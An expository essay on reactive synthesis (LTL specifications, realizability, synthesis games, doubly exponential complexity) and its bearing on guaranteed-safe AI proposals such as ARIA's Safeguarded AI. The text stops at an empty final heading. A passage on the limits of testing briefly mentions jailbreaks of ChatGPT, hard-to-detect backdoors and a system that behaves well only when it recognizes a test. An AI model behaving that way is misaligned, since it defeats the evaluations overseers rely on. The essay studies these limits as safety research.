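# Lessons from reactive synthesis for provably safe AI

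## What is reactive synthesis, and what did it promise?

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a logical statement of how the program must behave. It concerns reactive systems, which run indefinitely and respond to inputs they do not control. Examples include the arbiter that shares out a bus on a chip, a communication protocol and a robot's controller. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, and computer scientists have worked on it ever since. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner (2016) distinguishes these systems from data-transforming programs, which read some input, compute and stop. A sorting routine is correct if the list it returns is in order, but an arbiter never finishes, so its correctness has to be a property of the whole unending sequence of inputs and outputs.

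The environment is everything that supplies inputs to the system. The controller is the program or circuit that chooses the outputs. A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable; mathematically, it is the set of acceptable infinite input-output sequences. A synthesis algorithm takes a specification and a list of which signals are inputs and which are outputs. It either computes a controller that meets the specification whatever the environment does or shows that no such controller exists. A specification is realizable if such a controller exists.

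### An arbiter with two clients

Suppose two client circuits share one bus. Client 1 requests it by switching on a signal r1, client 2 by switching on r2, and an arbiter grants access with signals g1 and g2. In each time step, the clients set their requests, then the arbiter reads them and sets its grants. The clients are the environment and the arbiter is the controller.

The usual language for specifications of this kind is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences of events. Its formulas combine basic statements such as r1 ("client 1 is requesting now") using the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), plus a few operators that refer to later steps.

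| Operator | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds in the next step |
| F p | p holds now or in some later step ("eventually") |
| G p | p holds now and in every later step ("always") |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every step before that ("until") |

Two wishes, never to grant both clients at once and to grant every request eventually, become three formulas:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
- G (r1 → F g1)
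- G (r2 → F g2)

The first is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen, and a finite stretch of the run is enough to prove a violation. The other two are liveness properties, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite stretch can refute them, since the missing grant might still come in the next step.

A simple controller meets all three requirements. It alternates grants between client 1 and client 2 forever, without looking at the requests. It never grants the bus to both at once, and any request waits at most one step. Finkbeiner also gives a five-state machine that watches the requests and answers each one, but points out that alternation works just as well, because the formulas allow grants without an earlier request. This would surprise a designer who expected the arbiter to wait until a client asks. Walukiewicz, in *Synthesis with finite automata*,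 warns that an insufficiently accurate specification is very likely to produce "strange" solutions.

We now add a reasonable-sounding rule that a client that has the bus keeps it for as long as it keeps requesting it. *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022), a summer-school course, includes this rule in its own arbiter example.

- G ((r1 ∧ g1) → X g1)
- G ((r2 ∧ g2) → X g2)

With these two formulas added, no controller can meet the specification. The environment wins by switching on both requests in the first step and never switching them off. If the arbiter grants client 1 first, g1 must stay on in every later step because r1 stays on. The ban on double grants then keeps g2 off, so client 2 waits forever. If the arbiter grants client 2 first, client 1 starves instead, and if it never grants anyone, both starve.

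Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, had the same problem with a similar arbiter. The synthesis algorithm reported failure because nothing obliged a client to release the bus. The fix is to weaken the specification by adding an environment assumption, a condition under which the controller's guarantee holds. Here it could be G (g1 → F ¬r1), and likewise for client 2, so that whichever client holds the bus eventually stops requesting it. Under that assumption, the arbiter can let the current holder finish, hand the bus to the other client, and repeat this indefinitely.

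### Why one good run is not enough

The five formulas without the assumption are consistent. They are all true of a run in which client 1 requests the bus, receives it and withdraws its request, client 2 then does the same, and the two keep alternating. A satisfiability check, which looks for some sequence that makes a formula true, would therefore accept the specification. But this run depends on the clients making and withdrawing requests in this way, and the arbiter does not control the requests.

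A stricter test is whether every possible sequence of requests has an acceptable sequence of grants. The five formulas fail this too, since no sequence of grants is acceptable when both clients request forever. But even a specification that passes may be impossible to implement. For example, we can add to the three original formulas the rule g1 ↔ F r1, for the first step only. This rule says that client 1 gets the bus in the first step exactly if it requests the bus then or at any later time. Anyone who knew all the future values of r1 could satisfy this specification. But a controller has to decide in the first step, and the environment can leave r1 off until it sees the decision. If the controller sets g1, client 1 never makes a request, and if it doesn't, client 1 makes one in the second step. Pnueli says such specifications require "clairvoyance". Piterman states the corresponding condition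 on controllers, which is that they must be causal, meaning that the output at step n may depend only on the inputs up to step n.

In this example one premature decision ruins the controller, but in an example from Walukiewicz no single decision does. The device reads and writes streams of bits, and its output must contain finitely many 1s exactly if its input contains infinitely many. Every input stream again has a suitable output stream, but whoever supplies the input can make any device fail. They start by sending 0s. If the 0s continued forever, the output would need infinitely many 1s, so the device must eventually write a 1. They then send a single 1, go back to 0s until the device writes another 1, and keep repeating this. The input and output then both contain infinitely many 1s, which violates the specification.

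The difference is one of quantifiers:

- satisfiable: there is an input sequence and there is an output sequence that together meet the specification;
- answerable with hindsight: for every input sequence there is an output sequence that meets it;
- realizable: there is one controller that, for every input sequence, produces its outputs step by step and meets it.

Each condition implies the one above it, since at least one input sequence always exists. The examples show that neither converse holds.

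### Synthesis as a game

Realizability can be framed as a two-player game between the environment and the controller. In every step, the environment picks the inputs and the controller picks the outputs, and the game never ends. The controller wins if the resulting infinite sequence meets the specification. A strategy is a function from the history so far to the next move, which is also a fair description of a program, so a winning strategy for the controller is a correct controller. Treating the environment as an opponent means that the controller must meet the specification for every possible sequence of inputs, and doesn't require assuming that bus clients are malicious.

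A small case shows how an algorithm solves such a game. Suppose the arbiter still cannot make two grants at once, and must now answer every request in the same step or the next one. At the start of a step, all that matters is who is owed a grant in that step, which can be nobody, client 1, client 2, or both. The algorithm first removes the position where both are owed, because one grant cannot serve two clients. It then removes every position from which the environment has some input that leads to a removed position whatever the controller answers, and repeats this until nothing changes. In this case, it removes no others. If one client is owed a grant, the arbiter serves it, and afterwards at most the other is owed one. If nobody is owed a grant and both clients request one, the arbiter serves either and owes the other. The three remaining positions include the starting one, so the controller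 can win by serving whoever is owed a grant, and otherwise anyone who asks. With three clients, the environment wins. If all three request grants at once, at least two are left waiting whatever the arbiter does, so the algorithm removes every position.

The algorithm repeats a step that Piterman calls the control predecessor. Given a set W of positions, this step finds every position from which the controller can answer any input with an output that leads into W. Safety rules need only one loop of this step. Liveness rules take more work because no single position counts as a defeat. For the rule G (r1 → F g1), Finkbeiner uses a tracker with two states, one for "nothing pending" and one for "request pending", and the controller wins if the play returns to the first state infinitely often. The algorithm then nests two loops. The inner loop finds the positions from which the controller can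 force one more return, and the outer loop discards those from which it cannot keep forcing returns. For an arbitrary LTL formula, the algorithm first builds a suitable tracker, which is a deterministic automaton, and then solves the game on the tracker's states.

The game view also explains what a negative answer means. Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, proved that for specifications of this kind one of the two players always has a winning strategy. Both players can't have one, because if the two strategies played each other, the resulting sequence would have to both meet and violate the specification. It is harder to prove that at least one player has one. They also proved that the winner can play with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. So if a specification is realizable, an engineer could build a controller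 for it as a circuit. If it is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy that also needs only finite memory, like that of the two clients who never let go, and this strategy can be shown to whoever wrote the specification.

### What synthesis promised over model checking

The established alternative is model checking. An engineer writes the system, and a program checks all its possible runs against the specification. If a run violates the specification, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. For instance, given an arbiter that always prefers client 1, it would return the run in which client 1 requests the bus at every step and client 2 never gets it. The engineer then repairs the design and checks it again. Model checking therefore needs a controller to start from, whereas synthesis constructs one from the specification.

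"Why verify, if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction?" Pnueli asked at the start of the 2006 talk. Somebody specifies what the program should do, and the machine does both the programming and the debugging, or reports that no program can meet the specification. Pnueli also explained that this is harder than it sounds because "checking is easier than computing." A specification is a relation between inputs and outputs, whereas a program is a function. The relation x = y² is an adequate specification of a square-root routine, and anyone can check a proposed root by squaring it, but the relation contains no method for finding the root.

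The uses Pnueli proposed in 2006 were modest compared with the opening question. He suggested using synthesis to construct small blocks automatically when their speed and size are not critical, and to check whether a specification is realizable before anybody starts building. The second use is valuable even to people who never synthesize anything. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, 1989) describes how a team can verify an abstract description of its components that turns out to be impossible to implement, so the programmers quietly build something slightly different. The verification then doesn't apply to the system they built, which may deadlock.

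### From Church's question to the adversarial formulation

Church posed the question at a summer institute for symbolic logic at Cornell University, according to Friedman's (1963) review of *Application of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*. Church asked whether there is a method that, given a specification of a circuit's inputs and outputs, decides whether some circuit meets it and constructs one if so. The specifications were written in a logic with explicit time variables. In this logic, the first client's rule is that for every time x at which r1 is on, there is a time y, equal to x or later, at which g1 is on.

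Büchi had earlier found a partial answer. His procedure for deciding whether sentences of this logic are true can also check whether a particular finite automaton solves a particular specification, so one can list all finite automata and check each in turn. This search will find a solution if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and one can't tell while it is running which case applies. Büchi and Landweber gave a method that also detects when no solution exists in the 1967 report, whose journal version appeared in 1969. They remarked that the problem had "seemed rather hopeless" a few years before.

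Michael Rabin found another method at about the same time. He pictured a controller as an infinite tree that branches at each step according to the possible inputs, with the controller's output written at each node. A suitable automaton accepts exactly the trees that represent correct controllers, so the specification is realizable if the automaton accepts at least one tree. The method relies on a result that Rabin announced in *Decidability of Second-Order Theories and Automata on Infinite Trees* (1968). In 2022, Piterman judged the tree and game methods to be effectively the same and said that researchers still use them.

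Church's problem was therefore solved in principle within about a decade, but engineers still lacked a practical specification language. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) observed that the existing theory of program correctness dealt with programs that have a beginning and an end, and had ignored systems such as operating systems, for which halting is abnormal. Pnueli proposed two main notions for reasoning about these systems. Invariance covers properties such as mutual exclusion, and eventuality covers properties such as the granting of every request. These are the G and F in the arbiter's specification, and LTL grew out of this work.

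The first attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic, in the early 1980s, did not account for an environment that could act against the program. E. Allen Emerson and Edmund Clarke, and separately Zohar Manna and Pierre Wolper, treated a specification as realizable whenever it was satisfiable, and extracted a program from a satisfying model. Abadi and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming a closed system with no environment, and Pnueli commented that such solutions are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. Several people noticed the problem independently toward the end of the decade, according to a note on the paper by Abadi and colleagues. Pnueli and Roni Rosner required a synthesized module to satisfy its specification in every environment, including hostile ones. Abadi and colleagues, a group that included Wolper, defined realizability as a game between system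 and environment.

By 1989 the question therefore had its modern form. Pnueli and Rosner had also shown that, in the worst case, synthesis from LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Pnueli later said that this result put people off the subject for a long time. Abadi and colleagues mentioned automatic synthesis in passing in their conclusion, remarking that it "rarely produces usable results".

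Proposals for provably safe AI call for a similar guarantee on a far larger scale. The system would come with a proof that it will satisfy a formal specification under any behavior of the world that a formal model allows. Synthesis researchers have pursued that aim for nearly seventy years on problems as small as an arbiter, with yes-or-no signals and specifications a few lines long. The obstacles they met, and which ones they overcame, are the closest thing the AI proposals have to a track record.

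## What do the proposals for guaranteed-safe AI ask for, and which parts are a synthesis problem?

A synthesis algorithm takes a specification and constructs a controller. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI usually begin instead with a powerful AI system and the question of how to prove it safe to use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave several such proposals a common name and structure. Its seventeen co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity, as well as specialists in formal verification such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett.

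### World model, specification and verifier

By their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model and supplies evidence that others can audit.

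The guarantee can be a proof that no violation is possible, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes exact only with unlimited computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it cannot be precise, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

The arbiter needed no separate world model because its specification covered only requests and grants, the signals it reads and writes. Harm usually depends on things outside a system's inputs and outputs. For example, whether a chatbot's medical advice hurts someone depends on that person's body and what they do with the advice. A specification that rules out harm has to refer to both, so the verifier needs a model of how the advice affects them.

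AI developers currently rely mostly on testing, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a clean test result is weak evidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. An attacker could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. The result also applies only to the test conditions, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The most worrying case is a system that recognizes when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

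All of these inferences depend on deployment resembling the test, just as a proof relative to a world model depends on the model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They call for a portfolio in which tests that take few resources complement proofs that take many.

### How strong a guarantee?

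Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by the safety it would provide if it worked as intended. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned collection of causal models, which developers test against models written by scientists. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification holds in every possible world, much as the arbiter's has to hold for every sequence of requests.

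Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. Level 1 relies on human judges, and at level 2 a black-box AI interprets a rule written in natural language. Level 3 uses handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. Level 4 uses logic for the overall structure and neural networks to recognize concepts that are hard to define. At level 5, an AI composes the specification from parts that humans have audited, and at level 6, people write comprehensive formal rules by hand. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

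The verifier's scale has eleven levels, and levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic testing. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. At level 8, the verifier can also report how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that failure is impossible within the model also qualifies. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. For formal proofs they think level 9 is enough, since people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

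On these scales, reactive synthesis typically combines a level 3 specification with a level 9 guarantee. The AI proposals would keep as strong a guarantee but extend the specification and the world model to much harder subjects. People disagree about whether this is feasible, and proponents have answered some of the objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

### Proof-carrying code and the gatekeeper

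Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a particularly demanding version of guaranteed-safe AI. Software would carry a formal proof that it meets certain specifications, an idea George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. Hardware would run only software with a valid proof. A terrorist group trying to build a virus with AI would face a check at every stage. For instance, the chips would not run an uncertified design program, and the DNA synthesizer would not start without a proof of safety.

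They divide the development of such software into four steps:

1. discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge;
2. write the specification;
3. generate code that meets it;
4. generate a proof that the code meets it.

In 2023 they thought machine learning already outperformed people at the first step for many tasks. They wanted humans to remain in charge of the second, with help from AI, and called the third and fourth "the two really hard steps". A synthesis algorithm does these two steps together.

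Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker. They also expect that deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

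Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable superhuman AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. So if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The argument is limited because a proof may be too long for anyone to find, and any proof that is found covers only the formal description of the machine.

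The best-funded version came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out its original plan. It centres on a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools and checks that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. The workflow has four stages:

1. AI assistants help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification, and humans review every change.
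2. Developers train a neural network to do the task, in a form that makes verification easier.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the trained system is safe enough.
4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, examines the proof, and the system goes into use only if the proof is valid.

"Safe enough" here means that for every starting condition in some infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p%. The proof has to cover each condition separately. An ordinary evaluation estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite set of questions, so it can miss a rare but disastrous condition that barely affects the average or isn't in the sample.

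ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), gives the most capable AI in this workflow a role much like that of a synthesis algorithm. This AI would be too dangerous to deploy directly, but inside a secure box it would "synthesise task-specific solutions and proof certificates". According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA turned the programme toward tooling and cybersecurity in May 2026.

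### The same parts in the language of synthesis

Dalrymple and colleagues also define their framework mathematically, which makes the comparison with synthesis fairly exact. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. Apart from the probabilities, this is a strategy in the synthesis game. A world model m takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

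The world model returns a set of probability distributions so that it can represent both known and unknown odds. If the set has a single member, as for a fair die, the odds are known. If each distribution in the set makes one outcome certain, the model lists what could happen and gives no odds, which is how reactive synthesis treats the environment, the system's opponent in a game. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way, since an accurate model of human behaviour would have to be about as intelligent as a human. The world model would specify a range of possible human behaviours, and the verifier would have to confirm that the system is safe for all of them.

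The table matches the parts, with a controller that manages a power grid's battery as the example.

| Guaranteed-safe AI | Reactive synthesis | In a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Environment model and environment assumptions | How demand, weather and power plants change the battery's charge |
| Safety specification | Temporal formula | The charge never falls below a minimum |
| Policy | Controller | The rule for when to run a backup plant |
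| Verifier | Model checker, or a checker for a proof that someone else supplies | The program that confirms that the rule keeps the charge high enough |

Verification starts with π, m and ψ and finds ψ(π, m), while synthesis starts with only m and ψ and looks for a π that makes this value acceptable. The framework requires only verification and lets developers obtain the policy by any method, which in practice is usually training. Finding an acceptable policy is still a synthesis problem, which developers then try to solve with machine learning.

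Whether an acceptable policy exists depends only on the world model and the specification, so no training method can produce a policy that satisfies an unrealizable specification. A complete synthesis algorithm would report that the specification is unrealizable and return the environment's winning strategy. If training followed by proof search yields no proof, it is unclear whether no safe policy exists, training failed to find one, or the trained policy is safe but the prover failed to find a proof. Büchi's early search through all finite automata had a similar defect.

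Synthesis researchers normally assume that the world model and the specification are available. Producing them is a large part of the work for the AI proposals, but it is not part of the synthesis problem in either field.

### Balancing a power grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives examples of safety rules for a power grid, such as never letting the voltage drop below a certain level or always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power. A toy version of the second rule is small enough to solve by hand.

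Suppose a battery holds four units of energy and starts full. Each hour, demand exceeds supply by zero, one or two units, and the battery covers the shortfall. The controller sees the shortfall and decides whether to run a gas plant for that hour, which adds one unit. The charge must never fall below one unit.

In the vocabulary of synthesis, the environment picks the shortfall, the controller switches the plant on or off, and the specification is G (charge ≥ 1). This specification is unrealizable because, if the shortfall is two units every hour, the battery loses a unit an hour even with the plant running and is empty after four hours. An engineer might therefore assume that the hour after a two-unit shortfall never brings another shortfall, written G (shortfall = 2 → X shortfall = 0). The algorithm from the arbiter example now removes the positions with an empty battery. It then removes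 only those with one unit left, except directly after a two-unit shortfall, when the battery is sure to have an hour to recover. The controller may leave the plant off whenever the battery will still end the hour in one of the remaining positions, and must run it otherwise. The battery then never runs out, provided that the assumption holds.

In the guaranteed-safe AI approach, the charge is a continuous quantity, and the world model assigns probabilities to weather, demand and equipment failures. Developers train a neural network to keep costs down. The verifier searches for a proof that, from any starting charge above two units, the probability of dropping below one unit within 24 hours is, say, at most one in 10,000. If it finds conditions in which the network fails too often, developers can add them to the training data and try again. After deployment, a monitor checks whether incoming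 data still fit the world model.

Dalrymple describes a design in which the verifier also runs during operation. Before each action, it checks that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. It can still recover because the verifier confirmed this before the preceding action. The controller in a synthesis game follows the same logic, moving only to positions from which it can keep winning. The design also resembles the shields that synthesis researchers build for learning systems.

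### Where the two part ways

Running the gas plant all the time also satisfies G (charge ≥ 1) under the assumption, just as alternating grants satisfied the arbiter's specification. An engineer who derives the controller from the formula alone must include the cost of gas in the formula or accept an expensive solution. In the AI proposals, training can keep costs down while the specification covers only what must not go wrong. This makes the specification shorter, though not necessarily simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, so it can include properties that count as liveness in the theory of reactive systems.

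Specifications for AI may also include requirements that LTL cannot express. PCTL, one logic that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, can express requirements such as "the probability of reaching this state within ten steps is at most 1%". An example from Dalrymple requires that the probability of an AI controller harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing be at most one in 10,000. This rule compares what happens with what would have happened, whereas an LTL formula describes one run at a time.

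A specification that can't be guaranteed in the worst case can still be met with high probability. If two-unit shortfalls had a 1% chance in each hour, independently of one another, the chance of four in a row would be one in 100 million, and the engineer could do without the extra assumption for the next four hours. But independence is a bad assumption for a grid with wind power, because a calm spell can last for days. Using probabilities replaces the yes-or-no condition on the environment with a set of numbers that somebody has to justify.

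The arbiter's guarantee covers an infinite run, but a guarantee that relies on an imperfect world model weakens as the run gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε equal to one in 10,000, this bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. Dalrymple's article on blackouts mentions a standard from nuclear power of less than one chance in 10,000 of dangerous failure per year. Meeting it with this formula would require an ε of about one in 88 million. The formula is pessimistic, since an error in the model need not lead to an accident, but it explains why the proposals favour short guarantees, with a fresh verification before each renewal. Renewal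 alone doesn't improve the yearly figure, but it helps if people use the interval to correct the model, or if the monitor notices the error and the backup takes over in time.

Continuous quantities rule out the position-by-position method that solved the toy example. Dalrymple wants models whose state spaces need not be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. One way to prove safety in such cases is to find a barrier certificate. In its simplest form, this is a function that is at most zero in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system cannot reach an unsafe state, so finding one proves safety without exploring infinitely many states one by one.

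The verifier may also give a weaker guarantee than a model checker does. In a revised text of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple accepts verifiers from level 7 to level 9. Level 7 gives a guarantee only in the limit of infinite computation, so the estimate at deployment could still be wrong by an unknown amount.

### One research direction among many

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities for AI safety, drawn up after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. "Guaranteed safety by design" is one of six topics in its section on building AI systems, and formal verification appears again among the methods for checking them. According to the document, current techniques cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work may change that. Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark sat on the eight-member planning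 committee and also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI framework, so the topic's inclusion is not an outside endorsement.

Song and colleagues also describe a limit on rewriting learned knowledge as verified code. A physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm, but not the image processing they use to recognize their own mother. The researchers see this limit as partly an advantage, because a system built only from what an AI can put into verified code is less capable than the AI itself.

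*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining synthesis with learning more closely. In Delgrange's account, reinforcement learning scales well but offers no guarantees, while reactive synthesis offers guarantees but needs an explicit, finite model and an exhaustive search through it. Under the proposal, an agent would learn a simplified world model while it learns to act, and a verifier would keep estimating how far to trust that model. Delgrange objects to training first and verifying afterwards because the result is brittle when goals and surroundings keep changing. In a warehouse, for example, a delivery robot might find a shortcut that looks safe only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified.

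When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would propose a revised specification and write a small program that models the new situation. The verifier would check the program against the specification and report any counterexample, which the language model would use to revise them. Planning, reinforcement learning or reactive synthesis could then produce a policy from the revised specification and program. Synthesis would thus work on small models, where an exhaustive search is more likely to be feasible.

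This is an untested research agenda, which Delgrange published in a conference track for speculative ideas. It also moves the weak point to the language model, which may write both the specification and the world model that the verifier checks against it. If the language model wrongly believes that a passage is closed to forklifts, both can contain the same mistake and the check will succeed. In ARIA's original workflow, human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they have little time to do so when a robot rewrites its model in the middle of a delivery.

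## Why is it so expensive to compute a correct controller?

The game for the arbiter that had to answer every request in the same step or the next one had only four positions, so it could be solved on paper. For an arbitrary LTL formula, an algorithm has to construct the game first, and the game can be astronomically larger than the formula. The growth was even worse in the earlier logic that Church and Büchi used, where the automaton for a formula can grow as a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height increases with the length of the formula. Finkbeiner quotes Larry Stockmeyer, who wrote in a 1974 thesis that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed". LTL can express less than that logic, but its tower is only two exponentials high.

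### From a formula to a game

An example shows where the two exponentials come from. Visitors to a building type a code of k bits at the door. At some point a guard types a code, and a light must be on at that moment exactly if a visitor has typed the same code by then. The inputs are v (a visitor is typing), q (the guard is asking) and the bits b1 to bk. The output is the light. In LTL, the specification is:

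- G (q → X G ¬q) → (F (q ∧ light) ↔ F (v ∧ M1 ∧ … ∧ Mk))

Here Mi stands for (bi ∧ F (q ∧ bi)) ∨ (¬bi ∧ F (q ∧ ¬bi)), which means that the visitor's bit i agrees with the guard's. The part before the first long arrow is the assumption that the guard asks at most once. Each extra bit adds one M, so the length of the formula grows in proportion to k.

The classical procedure first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which reads a run step by step, may guess, and accepts the run if at least one sequence of guesses succeeds. For example, when a visitor types a code, the automaton can guess that the guard will ask about this one, store it and ignore all other visitors. For runs in which the light stays off, it can guess the guard's code at the start and check that no visitor types it. It never stores more than one code, so it needs roughly 2 × 2ᵏ states, or about 2,000 for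 ten-bit codes. In general, each state records which parts of the formula must hold for the rest of the run. A formula of length n has about n parts, and Finkbeiner gives a bound of 2^O(n) states, where O(n) means at most a constant multiple of n.

A controller can't rely on such guesses because it has to act before it knows whether they are right. *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis* (Vardi, 2018) describes nondeterministic automata as having "perfect foresight", which strategies lack. For example, the formula F G ¬r1 ∨ G F r1 means that client 1 either stops requesting for good or requests infinitely often. One of the two always happens, so every controller meets this specification. But an automaton for it may start by guessing which half will be true. If the controller had to make that guess during play, it would lose, because the client could then do the opposite.

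The second step of the procedure, determinization, therefore replaces the automaton with one that follows all possible guesses at once instead of guessing. In the door example, the new automaton must remember the set of codes that visitors have typed so far. There are 2ᵏ codes and hence 2^(2ᵏ) possible sets. Each set needs its own state, because any two sets differ in at least one code and the guard may ask about that code. A controller needs the same memory for the same reason.

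| Bits per code (k) | Possible codes | Sets of codes, and so controller states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8 | 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Every additional bit squares the number of states. Ten-bit codes already produce more states than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so a method that lists the states one by one cannot handle them.

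For infinite runs, it isn't enough to track the set of states that the guessing automaton could be in. In the earlier example, F G ¬r1, the automaton guesses at some point that client 1 has made its last request. If client 1 requests every second step, each guess fails one step later, but a new one replaces it. The set then contains a live guess infinitely often, although no single guess survives. In 1988, Shmuel Safra found a construction that keeps track of which guesses survive. It turns m states into at most 2^O(m log m), and Finkbeiner notes that a later result showed this to be optimal. Because m is itself exponential in the length of the formula, the total is doubly exponential. Vardi cites a 2005 experiment in which determinization turned an automaton with only 9 states into one with 1,059,057.

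The third step turns the deterministic automaton into a game. A position is the automaton's state and, when it is the controller's turn, the inputs that the environment has just chosen. Each state has a number, and the controller wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Games with this winning condition are called parity games. In 2018 Vardi listed as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm for them exists, but either answer would leave the overall running time doubly exponential. The game has doubly exponentially many positions but only exponentially many different numbers. If there are p positions and k different numbers, even an algorithm with running time p^k stays doubly exponential, since (2^(2ⁿ))^(2ⁿ) equals 2^(4ⁿ).

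Once the game is solved, the controller is easy to extract from the solution. The winner of a parity game can choose every move from the current position alone, so the controller needs no memory beyond the automaton's state, though it may need all of the automaton's states.

### What Pnueli and Rosner proved

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(2^p(n)) on an input of length n, for some polynomial p, and the procedure above shows that LTL synthesis is one of them. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can also be translated efficiently into a synthesis problem, so synthesis is at least as hard as any of them.

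Khalimov's dissertation *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) sketches the proof of hardness. The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with exponentially many memory cells. A player who wants the machine to accept its input makes some of the machine's choices, and an opponent makes the rest. The specification requires the controller to write out the machine's computation step by step until it accepts. The controller makes the first player's choices and the environment makes the opponent's. A short formula can check the written computation because n bits are enough to number 2ⁿ memory cells. A correct controller exists exactly if the machine accepts, and deciding whether such a machine accepts is as hard as any problem in 2EXPTIME.

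This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Most people believe that NP-complete problems, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, have no efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. For LTL synthesis, it is a theorem that no algorithm, even one discovered by an AI, can solve all instances in polynomial or even singly exponential time.

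The theorem is about the hardest formulas of each length. It doesn't establish how common they are or how hard any particular formula is, such as the arbiter's. It also measures the computation required against the length of the formula, which is a demanding standard because a short formula can describe an enormous controller. The controller may also be extremely slow to respond. The 2015 paper *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* deals with an extension of LTL in which a promised event must happen within some fixed number of steps. For some specifications that a controller can meet, the smallest number of steps it can guarantee is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

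### Finding a controller and writing it down

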